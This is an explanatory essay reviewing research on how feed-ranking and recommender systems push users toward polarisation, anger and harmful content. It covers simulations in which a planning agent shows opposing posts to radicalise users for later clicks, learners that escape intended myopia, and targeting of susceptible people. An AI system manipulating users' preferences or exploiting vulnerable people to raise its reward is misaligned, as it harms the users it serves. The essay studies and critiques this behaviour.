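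In the simulation, raising η from 0 to 100 increased the average distance between what people read and the truth from 2.4 to 3.6, and the gap between what the two sides read from 1.8 to 2.8. Engagement also rose, so a platform that wants engagement has a reason to choose a high η.

The effect of a higher η depends on who shares. If moderates are as willing to share as everyone else, a higher η pushes accurate items up, because most people's views are close to the truth, and misinformation and polarization fall. Germano and colleagues suggest this may describe travel reviews and other non-political content. For political news, they rely on a 2015 study by Bakshy and others of more than 10 million American Facebook users, in which shares clustered toward the ideological extremes. Shares of sports and entertainment stories did not.

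The model can also rank items separately for each side, giving less weight to the other side's clicks. This raises engagement and polarization no matter who does the sharing. It has little effect on average accuracy because it mostly replaces items slanted one way with items slanted the other.

### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018, Facebook made a change much like raising η. It began to rank posts by "meaningful social interactions", which it measured with a points system. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes the system from internal documents. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth five, and a significant comment or reshare was worth thirty. Facebook multiplied these points by a factor that depended on how closely the people involved were connected.

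Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the aim was to strengthen relationships and improve well-being, and that he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. According to the documents, Facebook was also responding to a decline in comments, likes and reshares through 2017, and employees feared that users might eventually leave.

The change worked by some measures. Time on the platform fell, the decline in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly rose in tests. According to one memo, posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy and meant more to users than those from distant acquaintances.

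But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users that summer, many felt that their feeds had got worse. Researchers at the company wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". Staff traced part of the problem to a component that promoted a post if people further down a chain of reshares seemed likely to comment on it or share it. Reducing the component's role for civic and health topics cut the spread of false content in early tests, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend the change to other topics if it materially reduced interactions. A company spokesman told the reporters that some partisan divisions had been growing long before Facebook existed.

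These documents mostly concern what people saw and posted. To look for effects on political attitudes, Germano and colleagues compared how two groups' survey answers shifted from before the change to after it, so that anything affecting both groups equally would cancel out.

In Italy, they compared people who used the internet to form political opinions with people who didn't, in a sample of 26,558. Before the change, 36% of respondents placed themselves outside the moderate centre. Afterwards, the internet users became 4.6 percentage points more likely to do so, relative to the others. Their affective polarization, meaning warmth toward their own political side and dislike of the other, rose by about 0.12 standard deviations. (The article's text puts this at 0.9, which doesn't match its own table.)

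Researchers compared US Facebook users with users of other social media in 11,234 survey responses. Facebook users became 4 to 7 percentage points more likely to call themselves very liberal or very conservative, depending on the method, from an average of 19%.

This evidence is suggestive but not strong. The Italian survey didn't ask about Facebook, although about 60% of the population used it. Italy also held a general election in March 2018. Leaving out January to March made the estimates larger, but people who followed the election online may have diverged from others for reasons unrelated to Facebook's ranking. The American surveys came at irregular intervals, which makes it hard to tell whether the two groups were already diverging, and one of the four American estimates isn't statistically significant.

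### What authors learn

Rankings also affect what people write. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive posts were the ones going viral. One post listed things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If each comment counted as significant, the comments alone added as much to the post's ranking score as 480,000 likes, before any multipliers. Videos and articles about animals or self-care did poorly. Peretti said that staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed had its own interest in complaining, since its traffic had fallen by 13%, but Facebook's data scientists cited the complaint in a memo.

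Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. If negative posts get just 20% more response, and a team adjusts its output in proportion, as the news app did with its two articles, that shift takes about eight rounds. Parties in Spain had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works".

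Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, calls ranking a selection environment because it rewards some messages and people who post learn which ones spread, which changes the supply for everyone. Even someone who follows that Polish party and reads its posts in chronological order gets four negative posts out of five.

Clementson argues that this helps explain how the risks can be serious even though short-term experiments on persuasion have had mixed results. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand users doesn't change the pool of posts, so both the treated users and the comparison group read the kinds of posts that authors have already learned to write.

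### What ranking adds to people's own choices

People chose newspapers that agreed with them long before feeds existed, and they would still click on confirming posts in a feed sorted by date. Jiang and colleagues partly accept this objection. In their theory, whether interests become extreme depends on the user, and a recommender can only speed up or slow down the process. They cite Bakshy and others, who found that people's own choices did more than Facebook's algorithm to create echo chambers.

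Agan and colleagues' data allow a rough comparison of the effects of ranking and users' own behaviour. Of the ten posts that American users most wanted to see, 44.7% came from friends of their own race. The share was 50.5% among the first ten posts in their feeds and 59.9% among the last ten posts they had reacted to or commented on. Ranking therefore added about six points and the users' own behaviour another nine. But the users chose from posts that Facebook had already ranked, and the ranking had learned from earlier choices, so the two effects can't really be separated.

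Germano and colleagues cite a larger estimate of the feed's role. In work by Braghieri and others, exposure to Facebook's feed accounts for 82% of the polarization in news consumption on the platform. But a feed also reflects which friends and pages someone follows, so the 82% doesn't measure the effect of ranking alone.

A more direct test compares a user's ranked feed with the same user's chronological feed. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) did this for Twitter. The tweets the algorithm picked expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. Users rated the algorithm's picks slightly higher overall, but they valued its political picks less than the political tweets in their chronological feed. So users' considered preferences don't fully explain the extra anger in political tweets.

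The content that ranking adds doesn't always agree with the user. A study of 715 American X users, published in 2026 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, found that the algorithm favours "ragebait", content that makes people angry. Bonk (2026), in *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, reports a larger effect on Democrats. According to *斯坦福大学研究* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, the researchers surveyed people's values and collected their feeds through a browser extension. They found that the algorithm tended to recommend posts at odds with the user's values. Such posts provoked replies, and the system then recommended more of them.

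Ranking drifts toward whatever gets a response, so feeds don't only show people posts they agree with. Infuriating posts from the other side also get responses, and they can confirm a prejudice about the people who write them. In the Twitter study, the algorithm's picks made users feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own side.

Platforms also seem able to adjust the drift toward anger. According to IT之家, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said that the company changed its algorithm after the results came out and that recommendations of ragebait had fallen about tenfold.

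## Matching people's tastes or changing them

A feed can get more clicks by finding out what people already like, or by changing what they like. Most of the drift described so far requires only finding out what they like. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that feeds change people's tastes, because the way to maximise clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and lists a resurgence of fascism among the consequences. Freitas-Groff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, quotes this passage and asks whether anything like it is happening.

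Russell's argument has four premises:

1. The system's reward is clicks.
2. What people see changes them.
3. People in some states of mind, such as those with extreme views, are easier to predict, so a system can get more clicks from them.
4. A learning system can discover sequences of recommendations that lead people into those states.

If all four are true, a system rewarded for clicks will tend to make people more predictable, even if nobody at the company intends it.

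### Checking the premises

Clicks are a reasonable shorthand for the reward, since feeds rank mostly by predicted engagement. But a user can be perfectly predictable and produce no reward, simply by never clicking on anything. Users produce more clicks when they have a strong, steady taste that the feed can serve. Suppose one reader clicks on 10% of all stories, and another clicks on 20% of crime stories and nothing else. A feed can get twice as many clicks from the second reader as from the first by showing the second only crime. The same would be true of a birdwatcher who clicked on 20% of stories about birds.

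Clearly, what people see changes them to some extent. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) cites studies of effects on mood, beliefs and preferences, but adds that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence recommenders have in practice. Some of the change may also be in what people know rather than what they want, though a system rewarded for clicks gains from both. Freitas-Groff points out that someone who discovers a new YouTube channel becomes more likely to click on its later videos, without necessarily wanting anything different.

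Users can also resist. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) presents a theoretical model in which people who know that content influences them can limit the shift in their opinions by consuming less of it, while still getting some benefit from the platform.

The idea that extreme views make people easier to predict has less support. In his written testimony to the US Senate, published in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), Russell says only that "common sense suggests" it. But the argument doesn't depend on extreme views. Carroll and colleagues give two more general reasons why some tastes are easier to satisfy: there may be more content for them, and people with strong preferences may engage more than people with neutral ones. For example, a feed with a huge stock of football clips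 would gain by turning people into football fans.

The fourth premise is the hardest to check. Russell relies on "theoretical analysis and simulations" to support it, and says that secrecy at social media companies prevents the large-scale experiments that could settle the matter.

### Small gains and a lot of noise

Freitas-Groff accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change people's preferences, but doubts that current ones do. Making people more predictable is hard, so any gain from it would be swamped by noise and by the much larger gains from showing people what they already like.

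An invented example helps separate the two parts of this objection. Suppose that watching a certain video raises a user's chance of clicking on each later recommendation from 10% to 10.1%, and that the change lasts for 200 recommendations. The platform gains 0.2 clicks on average. Showing this video instead of one with a click chance two percentage points higher loses it only 0.02 clicks, a tenth of the gain. So a tiny change in a person, if it lasts, can gain the platform more clicks than a better match would.

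Noise is a bigger obstacle. A typical user clicks on about 20 of the 200 recommendations, but some users click far more than others. If individual click rates have a standard deviation of five percentage points, reliably detecting the extra fifth of a click takes about 46,000 users who saw the video and as many who didn't. Large platforms have enough users for that, but somebody has to set up the system to compare what the two groups do 200 recommendations later, and a model trained to predict the next click doesn't make that comparison.

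Changing someone's preferences probably takes prolonged exposure, and so many recommendations, according to the discussion on a forum copy of the post (zdgroff, 2021). Freitas-Groff, who writes there as zdgroff, expects the clicks on those videos to affect the reward far more than any later change in the person's behaviour.

A commenter called reallyeli offers the simpler explanation that a system that maximises clicks shows people extreme content because they click on it. They may then become more extreme, but the system would have made the same choice if they hadn't. To tell the two explanations apart, reallyeli suggests letting an algorithm choose between an item that many people will click on and one that fewer will click on but that polarises those who do. Choosing the second would mean giving up clicks now for more clicks later.

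A myopic learner gains nothing by giving up clicks now to get more later, because its reward doesn't count later clicks. This is a serious objection to Russell's argument, because many ranking formulas look myopic. Myopia seems to rule out changing people as a strategy, but harm could still occur, since even simple bandits changed users' interests as a by-product in the simulations by Jiang and colleagues.

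### How a short-sighted learner can come to invest

Keeping a learner myopic is harder than it sounds. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study cases where an algorithm changes the data it will later receive, which they call auto-induced distributional shift. This shift can be desirable, as when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts by making drivers brake.

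In a feed, it can happen in two ways:

- **The system changes who uses the service.** A site that promotes inflammatory stories may attract people with extreme views and drive moderates away.
- **The system changes the users themselves.** People who have seen a false story before tend to find it more believable, and may click on similar stories more often.

Driving users away can make a system appear to improve. Suppose it correctly predicts the clicks of 500 users 90% of the time and those of another 500 users 60% of the time, for an average of 75%. If half of the second group leaves, average accuracy rises to 80%, though the model is no better than before. A company that counts total clicks would notice the loss, but one that looks only at accuracy or click rates might mistake it for progress.

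Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though it didn't exist. Myopia is one way to hide the incentive to change users, and they built some very simple tests to see how well it works. In one, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating loses half a point now but gains a full point in the next round, much like showing a less clickable post today to get more clicks tomorrow. The learner counts only the current round, so it should never cooperate.

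Ordinary learners passed this test. The researchers then used population-based training, which trains many learners, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts their settings. With large populations, the learners often cooperated. A learner that always cooperates gets 0 points a round, while one that never does gets −½, so the method copies the cooperators. Each learner's training still doesn't count future points, but the selection among learners favours those that give up points now to get more later.

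Some learners failed even without selection. Q-learning is a reinforcement learning method that estimates the reward to expect from each action. With its discount factor set to 0, it should be myopic, but in three of five runs it cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time. If the learner were equally likely to have cooperated or refused on its previous move, refusing would earn 0 on average and cooperating would earn −½. But the learner tends to repeat its moves. Refusing after refusing earns −½ and cooperating after cooperating earns 0, so the two estimates move closer together, and the learner can get stuck cooperating.

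The researchers also simulated a news feed. They assumed that seeing an article always increases a user's interest in its topic, and that users become more or less loyal to the service depending on how much the top article interests them. They scored the recommender on how accurately it predicted clicks. Population-based training made it more accurate, and also made users' interests drift faster and further. The mix of users changed faster too, and typically only one type was left after a few hundred steps.

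Selection increased the drift in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate and reduced it in less accurate ones. This fits Freitas-Groff's objection fairly well for weak systems, which still have a lot to gain from matching people's tastes, but is less reassuring about strong ones.

Krueger and colleagues tried rotating the learners among several copies of the environment, so that no learner would benefit from its own investments. That largely worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

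Companies also select among versions of their software, usually with A/B tests, which show different versions to randomly chosen groups of users. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects* (Simionato, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at Huawei for estimating how a change affects users' long-term behaviour and remaining value to the company, including losses from people who leave. A company that keeps whichever version does best on such a test is selecting for effects on users that none of its models plans for. This selection is probably much weaker than in the news simulation, because tests on people's long-term behaviour take weeks, while the simulation selected among 20 recommenders every ten steps and copied everything the winners had learned.

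### A simulated feed that polarises users first

A learner that plans ahead has an explicit incentive to change people's tastes. Kasirzadeh and Evans call it user tampering when a system manipulates people's opinions as part of its strategy for maximising long-term engagement. Their definition compares the strategy the system has learned with the one that the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. If the two ever recommend different things in the same situation, the system is exploiting user tampering. Researchers can create both worlds in a simulation, but not with real users.

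Their simulated feed makes 30 recommendations to each of five users, drawing each one from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The "strong left" user, for instance, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing posts and a 10% chance of clicking on centrist or right-wing posts. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, their chance of clicking on left-wing posts rises, up to a limit of 75%, and the reverse happens to right-wing users. A Q-learning agent gets one point per click and gives later clicks almost the same weight as immediate ones.

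With left-wing users, the agent learned a strategy in three stages. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it mostly showed centrist and left-wing posts, and the responses indicated what kind of user it had. During the second quarter, it mainly showed right-wing posts, which these users rarely clicked on. In the second half, it showed left-wing posts to users who were now keener on them. It did the opposite with right-wing users, and mostly showed centrist posts to centrist users. The agent used the same strategy when the researchers tested it on new types of partisan users that were not in its training.

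This is the sacrifice that reallyeli's test is meant to detect. It can get more clicks overall. Suppose each right-wing post raises the strong left user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts by a tenth of its current value (the number is invented). Showing only left-wing posts gets 12 clicks on average. Showing seven right-wing posts first gets 0.7 clicks from those and 17.25 from the remaining 23 posts, for a total of about 18.

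A smaller effect can also be enough. By the same arithmetic, one right-wing post is worth showing if it raises the later click chance by more than about 2.6% of its value, for instance from 40% to just over 41%. Over 1,000 recommendations, an increase of less than a tenth of a percent would be enough. A longer horizon therefore makes smaller influences worth pursuing, but only if they last. Smaller influences are also harder to detect.

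Kasirzadeh and Evans programmed the polarising effect into their simulation, in a form they describe as greatly simplified. They drew on a 2018 study by Bail and others, which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. The simulation therefore cannot show whether real posts have this effect. It does support Russell's fourth premise, because nobody gave the agent information about the effect or how to use it.

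The agent's strategy didn't get many more clicks than a cruder one, which recommends at random for the first ten posts and then sticks with the source that has done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans think this makes the result more worrying, because the agent kept converging on tampering even though a safer policy earned similar rewards. But the ten random recommendations include three or four opposing posts on average, so the crude policy also polarises partisan users somewhat, and probably gets some of its clicks that way.

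A company or government could also reward such a system for changing opinions directly. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) simulates agents with incentives to polarise or depolarise users. Sparr says the work isn't meant to prove that anyone is doing this now, or that current technology would allow it.

### Putting a number on unwanted change

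Rewarding the system according to a fixed model of what each user wanted at the start would remove the incentive to tamper. But as Kasirzadeh and Evans note, someone who became interested in politics of their own accord would still rarely see political content in their feed. A better measure has to allow for changes in taste that would have happened without the system's influence.

Carroll and colleagues try to forecast the effect of a new recommender in two steps. First, they train a neural network on records of what users saw and chose. The network estimates a user's current tastes and uses them to predict the next choice. Then they let the new recommender make recommendations to a user simulated by the network, add the predicted choice to the record, and repeat.

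The researchers then compare the forecast with "safe shifts", changes in taste that they trust not to be especially harmful. The first baseline is the user's initial tastes, unchanged. The second is the tastes the user would have developed with a recommender that picks at random, which stands in for having no recommender. For each baseline, the researchers ask how much a user with those tastes would have valued the items that the real user chose. If that user would have valued them very little, the recommender has led the real user to develop unusual tastes.

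They tested the method on simulated users whose true tastes they knew. Each user's taste is a direction on a circle and starts near 130 degrees. Users' choices are less random around 80 and 270 degrees, so a recommender gets more engagement from users whose tastes move there. Users also tend to adopt tastes that they expect the feed to satisfy.

| Value of the chosen items, judged by | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
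| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, and it moved users' tastes away from where they started and into one small region. By their initial standards, the users' eventual choices were worthless. The myopic recommender pushed tastes the same way, but less strongly. The long-horizon recommender's total score was 35% worse than the myopic one's, which was 40% worse than that of a long-horizon recommender trained to maximise the total.

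That last comparison suggests that planning isn't harmful in itself. Once the reward included the two baselines, the planner did better than the myopic learner because it could also plan to avoid unwanted change. It got about 30% less engagement than the unpenalised planner.

The percentages depend on giving all three measures equal weight. If each baseline counted for less than about a third as much as the user's tastes at the time, the unpenalised planner would beat the myopic recommender. The baselines are also debatable, because discovering chess through a feed and loving it for years would count as a problem under both. The researchers accept that their method will sometimes penalise harmless systems, and see it as a way to flag systems that need a closer look.

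The method ranked the recommenders correctly even when it had to estimate users' tastes from their choices, but its scores were too favourable. It gave an unpenalised planner trained on the simulated users a score of 7.17, when the true score was 3.36.

Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting where manipulation is rewarded, and say that not all real settings will be like that. They expect real people to change in more complicated ways. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) criticises recent models of changing preferences more broadly, for having little basis in psychology and making implausible predictions. All these simulations are much better evidence about what a planner would do with an opportunity to change people than about how often such opportunities arise.

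### Which real systems plan ahead

Reports that a platform uses reinforcement learning don't settle whether it plans ahead. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) say in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* that two deployed systems of this kind, OneRec and OxygenREC, learn to agree with a model that ranks items rather than to optimise long-term reward. They add that the models that gather candidates for a feed are typically myopic. A commenter in the discussion with zdgroff pointed out that Facebook has experimented with reinforcement learning for its notifications, though it wasn't clear whether a bandit would have done the same job.

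Some systems do optimize over a longer period. YouTube has tested a recommender trained with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method, as one part of its larger system. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the recommender changed watch time by less than 1%.

*Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes Spotify's approach, which uses one model to predict whether a user will try an item and another to forecast how strong a listening habit will follow. Like the planner that preferred a serial to a one-off clip, such a system can favour a podcast that fewer people will try if those who do will keep listening. Spotify was already using this approach in several parts of its app when researchers published it in 2023. It comes closer than most to Russell's mechanism because its designers want recommendations to form habits, which they believe make listeners more satisfied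 in the long run.

*RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025), one of several methods published by Pinterest's researchers, trained a planner to maximise engagement over a whole session. In a live test on a video platform, people watched 15.81% more videos for over ten seconds than with a conventional recommender. Planning produced a large gain, but the planner looked ahead only to the end of the session. It also learned from a simulator, built from an existing one-step model, in which a user's recent responses change during the session but their general interests stay fixed. It could therefore learn that one good video makes people more likely to watch the next, but it could hardly learn to change someone's political views over several months.

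Other methods look further ahead by predicting a later event, without planning a sequence of recommendations. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a two-month Pinterest experiment with about 12 million users in each group. The system learned which items people would come back to within a day or a week, and the number of active users rose by about 0.1%. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a test of rewards for later engagement on 1.5% of Pinterest's home feed traffic over three to four weeks.

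Planning was in use by 2026, but it wasn't the norm. Ben Ayed and colleagues wrote in 2025 that reinforcement learning in web-scale recommenders "remains scarce", and most known examples look ahead by a session or a few weeks. But companies don't publish everything, and a small effect on a very large platform can still involve many people.

*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou with one of the longest horizons. It estimates the long-run value of matching a particular viewer with a particular creator. On the company's short-video feed, it raised watch time by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. On a live-streaming feed, in a test with more than 20 million users in the treatment group, it raised revenue by 38.64%. The revenue figure doesn't show whether the system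 made viewers more attached to the streamers they watched or found the viewers who were already most likely to become attached and spend money.

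## How a learning system finds the people it can influence

Finding the viewers who are already most likely to spend money is much easier than changing people. The gain appears in the next click or purchase, so the learner doesn't need to plan, and making it myopic doesn't prevent this. But the people who respond most strongly to a piece of content may also be the ones it harms.

### Clicking, being influenced and being harmed

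Suppose a betting company advertises a Saturday offer to three people. Carol bets every Saturday and taps the ad because it is the quickest way into the app. Dan and Erin bet only when something reminds them. Dan loses a few dollars he can spare, and Erin loses her rent money. The company records three taps and three bets, but the ad made no difference to Carol, got Dan to bet without hurting him much, and harmed Erin.

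A system rewarded for clicks or purchases learns to predict response, meaning the chance that someone acts after seeing the ad. Influence is the difference between two chances:

effect of the ad = chance of acting with the ad − chance of acting without it

If Carol has a 90% chance of betting whether or not she sees the ad, the ad has no effect on her. If the ad raises Dan's and Erin's chances from 10% to 40%, its effect on each of them is 30 percentage points, but the system still ranks Carol first.

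Nobody can observe this effect in one person, because that person either saw the ad on a given Saturday or didn't. Researchers can estimate it by showing something to a random part of a group and comparing people with similar records who did and didn't see it. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, did this with more than 53,000 community college students in New York, some of whom got texts and emails reminding them to renew their financial aid applications. The reminders raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37% to 43% in 2017, and from 38% to 50% in 2018.

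The researchers then asked which students a college should remind if it could remind only half of them. Choosing the students least likely to apply on their own, who seem to need a reminder most, worked very poorly, while choosing the most likely ones worked well. The best policy gave priority to students whose likelihood of applying was in the middle, and in one year it achieved about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone.

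Arithmetic helps explain why the middle did best. If a reminder multiplies every student's odds of applying by 1.3, a 5% chance rises to 6.4%, a 50% chance to 56.5%, and a 95% chance to 96.1%.

So a system that only predicted who would apply would have found persuadable students reasonably well, more or less by luck. But Athey and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Ascarza of a customer retention programme, in which targeting the customers most likely to leave worked considerably worse than targeting those the programme was most likely to affect.

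People can click on an ordinary post only if they see it, so the click is an effect of showing it. But the click doesn't directly measure what the post does to them afterwards. A system rewarded by clicks finds the people a post changes or harms only if those people also click more than others. That is often plausible. People in debt, for example, probably click more on offers of quick money and have more to lose from them. But if people who have lost a relative in a car crash scroll past crash videos, the system learns to show them fewer, which protects them even though nobody planned it.

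### One harmful item and 300 million users

Suppose a feed has 300 million users, and 2% of them are susceptible to a certain kind of video, say one that promises to win back gambling losses. These 6 million people click on such videos 20% of the time, and everyone else clicks 2% of the time. A harmless rival, a cooking video, draws clicks from 5% of everyone. (The numbers are invented, though researchers also used a 2% share of exploitable users in an experiment with chat assistants.)

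Averaged over all users, the harmful video gets

0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 2% = 2.36%

so a feed that shows everyone the same thing picks the cooking video. A personalised learner compares the two for each user. If p is the chance that a user is susceptible, the harmful video's expected click rate is 2% + 18% × p. That is more than 5% whenever p is above one in six.

A new user has a 2% probability, p, of being susceptible. Susceptible users are ten times as likely to click as anyone else, so a click multiplies the odds that the user is susceptible by 10, while passing over the video multiplies them by about 0.82. A click the first time the video is shown raises p from 2% to about 17%, which is just enough for the learner to choose the harmful video. Four clicks in ten showings raise it to about 98%. The learner only needs to estimate each user's click rate to do this, without any notion of harm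 or susceptibility.

After one showing to everyone, most of the people it has picked are false positives. About 1.2 million susceptible users click, but so do about 5.9 million others, because 2% of a very large group is a lot of people. Later showings sort them. This is what ten showings to everyone would reveal:

| Clicks in ten showings | Susceptible users | Other users | Chance that such a user is susceptible |
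| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 640,000 | 240 million | 0.3% |
| 1 | 1.6 million | 49 million | 3% |
| 2 | 1.8 million | 4.5 million | 29% |
| 3 | 1.2 million | 245,000 | 83% |
| 4 or more | 725,000 | 9,000 | 99% |

If the feed then showed the harmful video to everyone with at least two clicks, it would reach 62% of the susceptible users and 1.6% of the rest.

Testing everyone ten times, however, would get the feed about 79 million fewer clicks than showing the cooking video, and it would take roughly 190 more rounds of showing each user the better choice to make up the loss. A learner that maximizes only the next click would show the video a second time only to the 7.1 million people who clicked the first time. Anyone who ignored it the second time would fall to 14%, below the threshold, and be shown the cooking video again. That would leave 240,000 susceptible users and 118,000 others,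 and the learner would stop showing the video to any of them only after they ignored it twelve times in a row. After twelve more showings, about nine in ten of those remaining would be susceptible. But they would make up less than 4% of all susceptible users, because the learner would stop showing the video to most of the other susceptible users after one or two showings.

Even this more efficient learner has to show everyone the video once. A learner that already had a good estimate of the average and never explored wouldn't show it to anyone.

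The example also gives the harmful video a weak competitor. A real feed compares it with the best of many candidates for each user. If susceptible users clicked on videos about some harmless topic 25% of the time, the harmful video would never rank first for them, even if the system had identified them with certainty. It could still appear further down the page.

### Traits that nobody names

The system can skip much of this testing if susceptible users have something in common. Suppose half of them, 3 million people, watch betting highlights after midnight, and 7 million other users do too. Of these 10 million, 30% are susceptible and 7.4% click on the harmful video. A trial on a random 1% of all users would include about 100,000 people from this group, which is plenty to distinguish 7.4% from 5%. The feed could then show the video to all 10 million, including people who have never clicked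 on anything like it.

Nobody has to label the susceptible users, because people who behave alike already have similar embeddings. The time of day or a recent purchase can be enough of a clue. *A model of behavioral manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2023) mentions retailers that predict from their data which women are pregnant and send them ads for baby products. It also mentions companies that estimate customers' "prime vulnerability moments" and advertise beauty products to them at those times.

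Advertisers can also directly ask for people similar to those on a list they already have. *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) describes how this works in Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool. The advertiser uploads the names, email addresses or phone numbers of a group of people, such as past buyers, and Facebook matches them to its accounts. The advertiser then chooses a country and a percentage of its population, from 1% to 10%, and Facebook fills the new audience with users who share "common qualities" with the people on the list. The advertiser doesn't have to know what those qualities are. A shop can use this to find more keen gardeners, and a scammer could use it to find people who resemble past victims.

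Removing sensitive information from the tool's inputs does little to stop it from reproducing a trait. After a lawsuit over housing discrimination, Facebook built a version for housing, credit and job ads that ignored age, gender, postcode and several other profile fields. Sapiezynski and colleagues gave both versions lists of 10,000 New York voters and ran the same bland ad for Google's search engine. When the list contained only women, the ordinary tool's audience was 96.1% women and the restricted tool's was 91.2%. When the list contained only men, the audiences were over 99% and over 95% men, respectively. Users' other behaviour was informative enough to replace the missing fields, and the researchers don't think Facebook built the restricted tool incorrectly.

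Gender is easy to infer because men and women behave differently online in many ways. People who are easily drawn into gambling might have much less in common. But in the example, only one in six members of the audience needs to be susceptible for the harmful video to outperform the alternative.

Advertisers can also leave more of the search to the platform. El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* that Meta's Advantage+ system treats an advertiser's description of the audience as a suggestion. The system may show the ad to other people instead if Meta's models predict that they are more likely to respond.

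The results of this sorting can be seen in the ads people are shown. In 2022, Meta removed the options for targeting people by political beliefs, health causes, religion and sexual orientation. *When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 435,000 ad showings on Facebook, which 891 Australian volunteers recorded with a browser plugin. From the ads alone, a language model inferred people's party preference, employment status and education better than guesses based on census data, and about as well as human judges or better. The ads from a single browsing session were enough for a useful profile. The ads people see therefore depend on traits that advertisers can no longer select directly, though the study doesn't show how much of this comes from Meta's predictions and how much from the targeting options that advertisers still have.

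These inferences are also sometimes wrong. Gorman and Armstrong imagine someone searching for advice about a nose that is still dripping after a fight. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from searches, might have counted that search as a sign of influenza. A feed can make many such errors and still get more clicks by showing the harmful video to everyone who watches betting highlights after midnight, even though most of them aren't susceptible.

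### Learning which products will fool whom

In the 300-million-user example, a few people are susceptible to one item. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a platform with many products, any of which might mislead a given customer. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024) presents a later version of their model, in which the platform offers a user one product at a time and sets the price. A product is either good, and worth 1 to the user, or bad, and worth 0. The user can find out which only through experience. Only bad products disappoint, and they all do eventually, but some are "glossy", meaning that something hides their faults for a while. The paper's examples include mobile games that attract players with sophisticated graphics and let them succeed early on.

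Without AI, the platform knows no more than the user about which products are glossy, meaning that they look better than they are. AI lets the platform use data on similar people to predict which products will look that way to this particular user. The user doesn't realise the platform can do this, and so infers nothing about a product from the platform's decision to offer it.

Suppose the user thinks a product has a 50% chance of being good, and that one bad product in five is glossy. The platform charges what the user believes the product is worth, so the price starts at 0.50. Every day without a disappointment makes the user more confident. If the gloss never wears off, the user's estimate climbs toward

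0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.83

and the user ends up paying 0.83 for something worth nothing. A product that the platform knows isn't glossy has a 56% chance of being good, but also a 44% chance of disappointing the user, after which the platform can't sell it at any price. The platform can therefore earn more from the product it knows to be bad.

The result depends on how long the gloss lasts. If it wears off quickly, selling glossy products isn't profitable, so the platform uses what it knows to steer people toward better ones, and both sides gain. If it lasts a long time, the platform gains and users lose. A wider choice can then leave users worse off, at least when the products look about equally promising at first. With the numbers above, each product has a 10% chance of being glossy, so the chance that a platform has at least one glossy product to offer is 65% with 10 products and over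 99% with 50.

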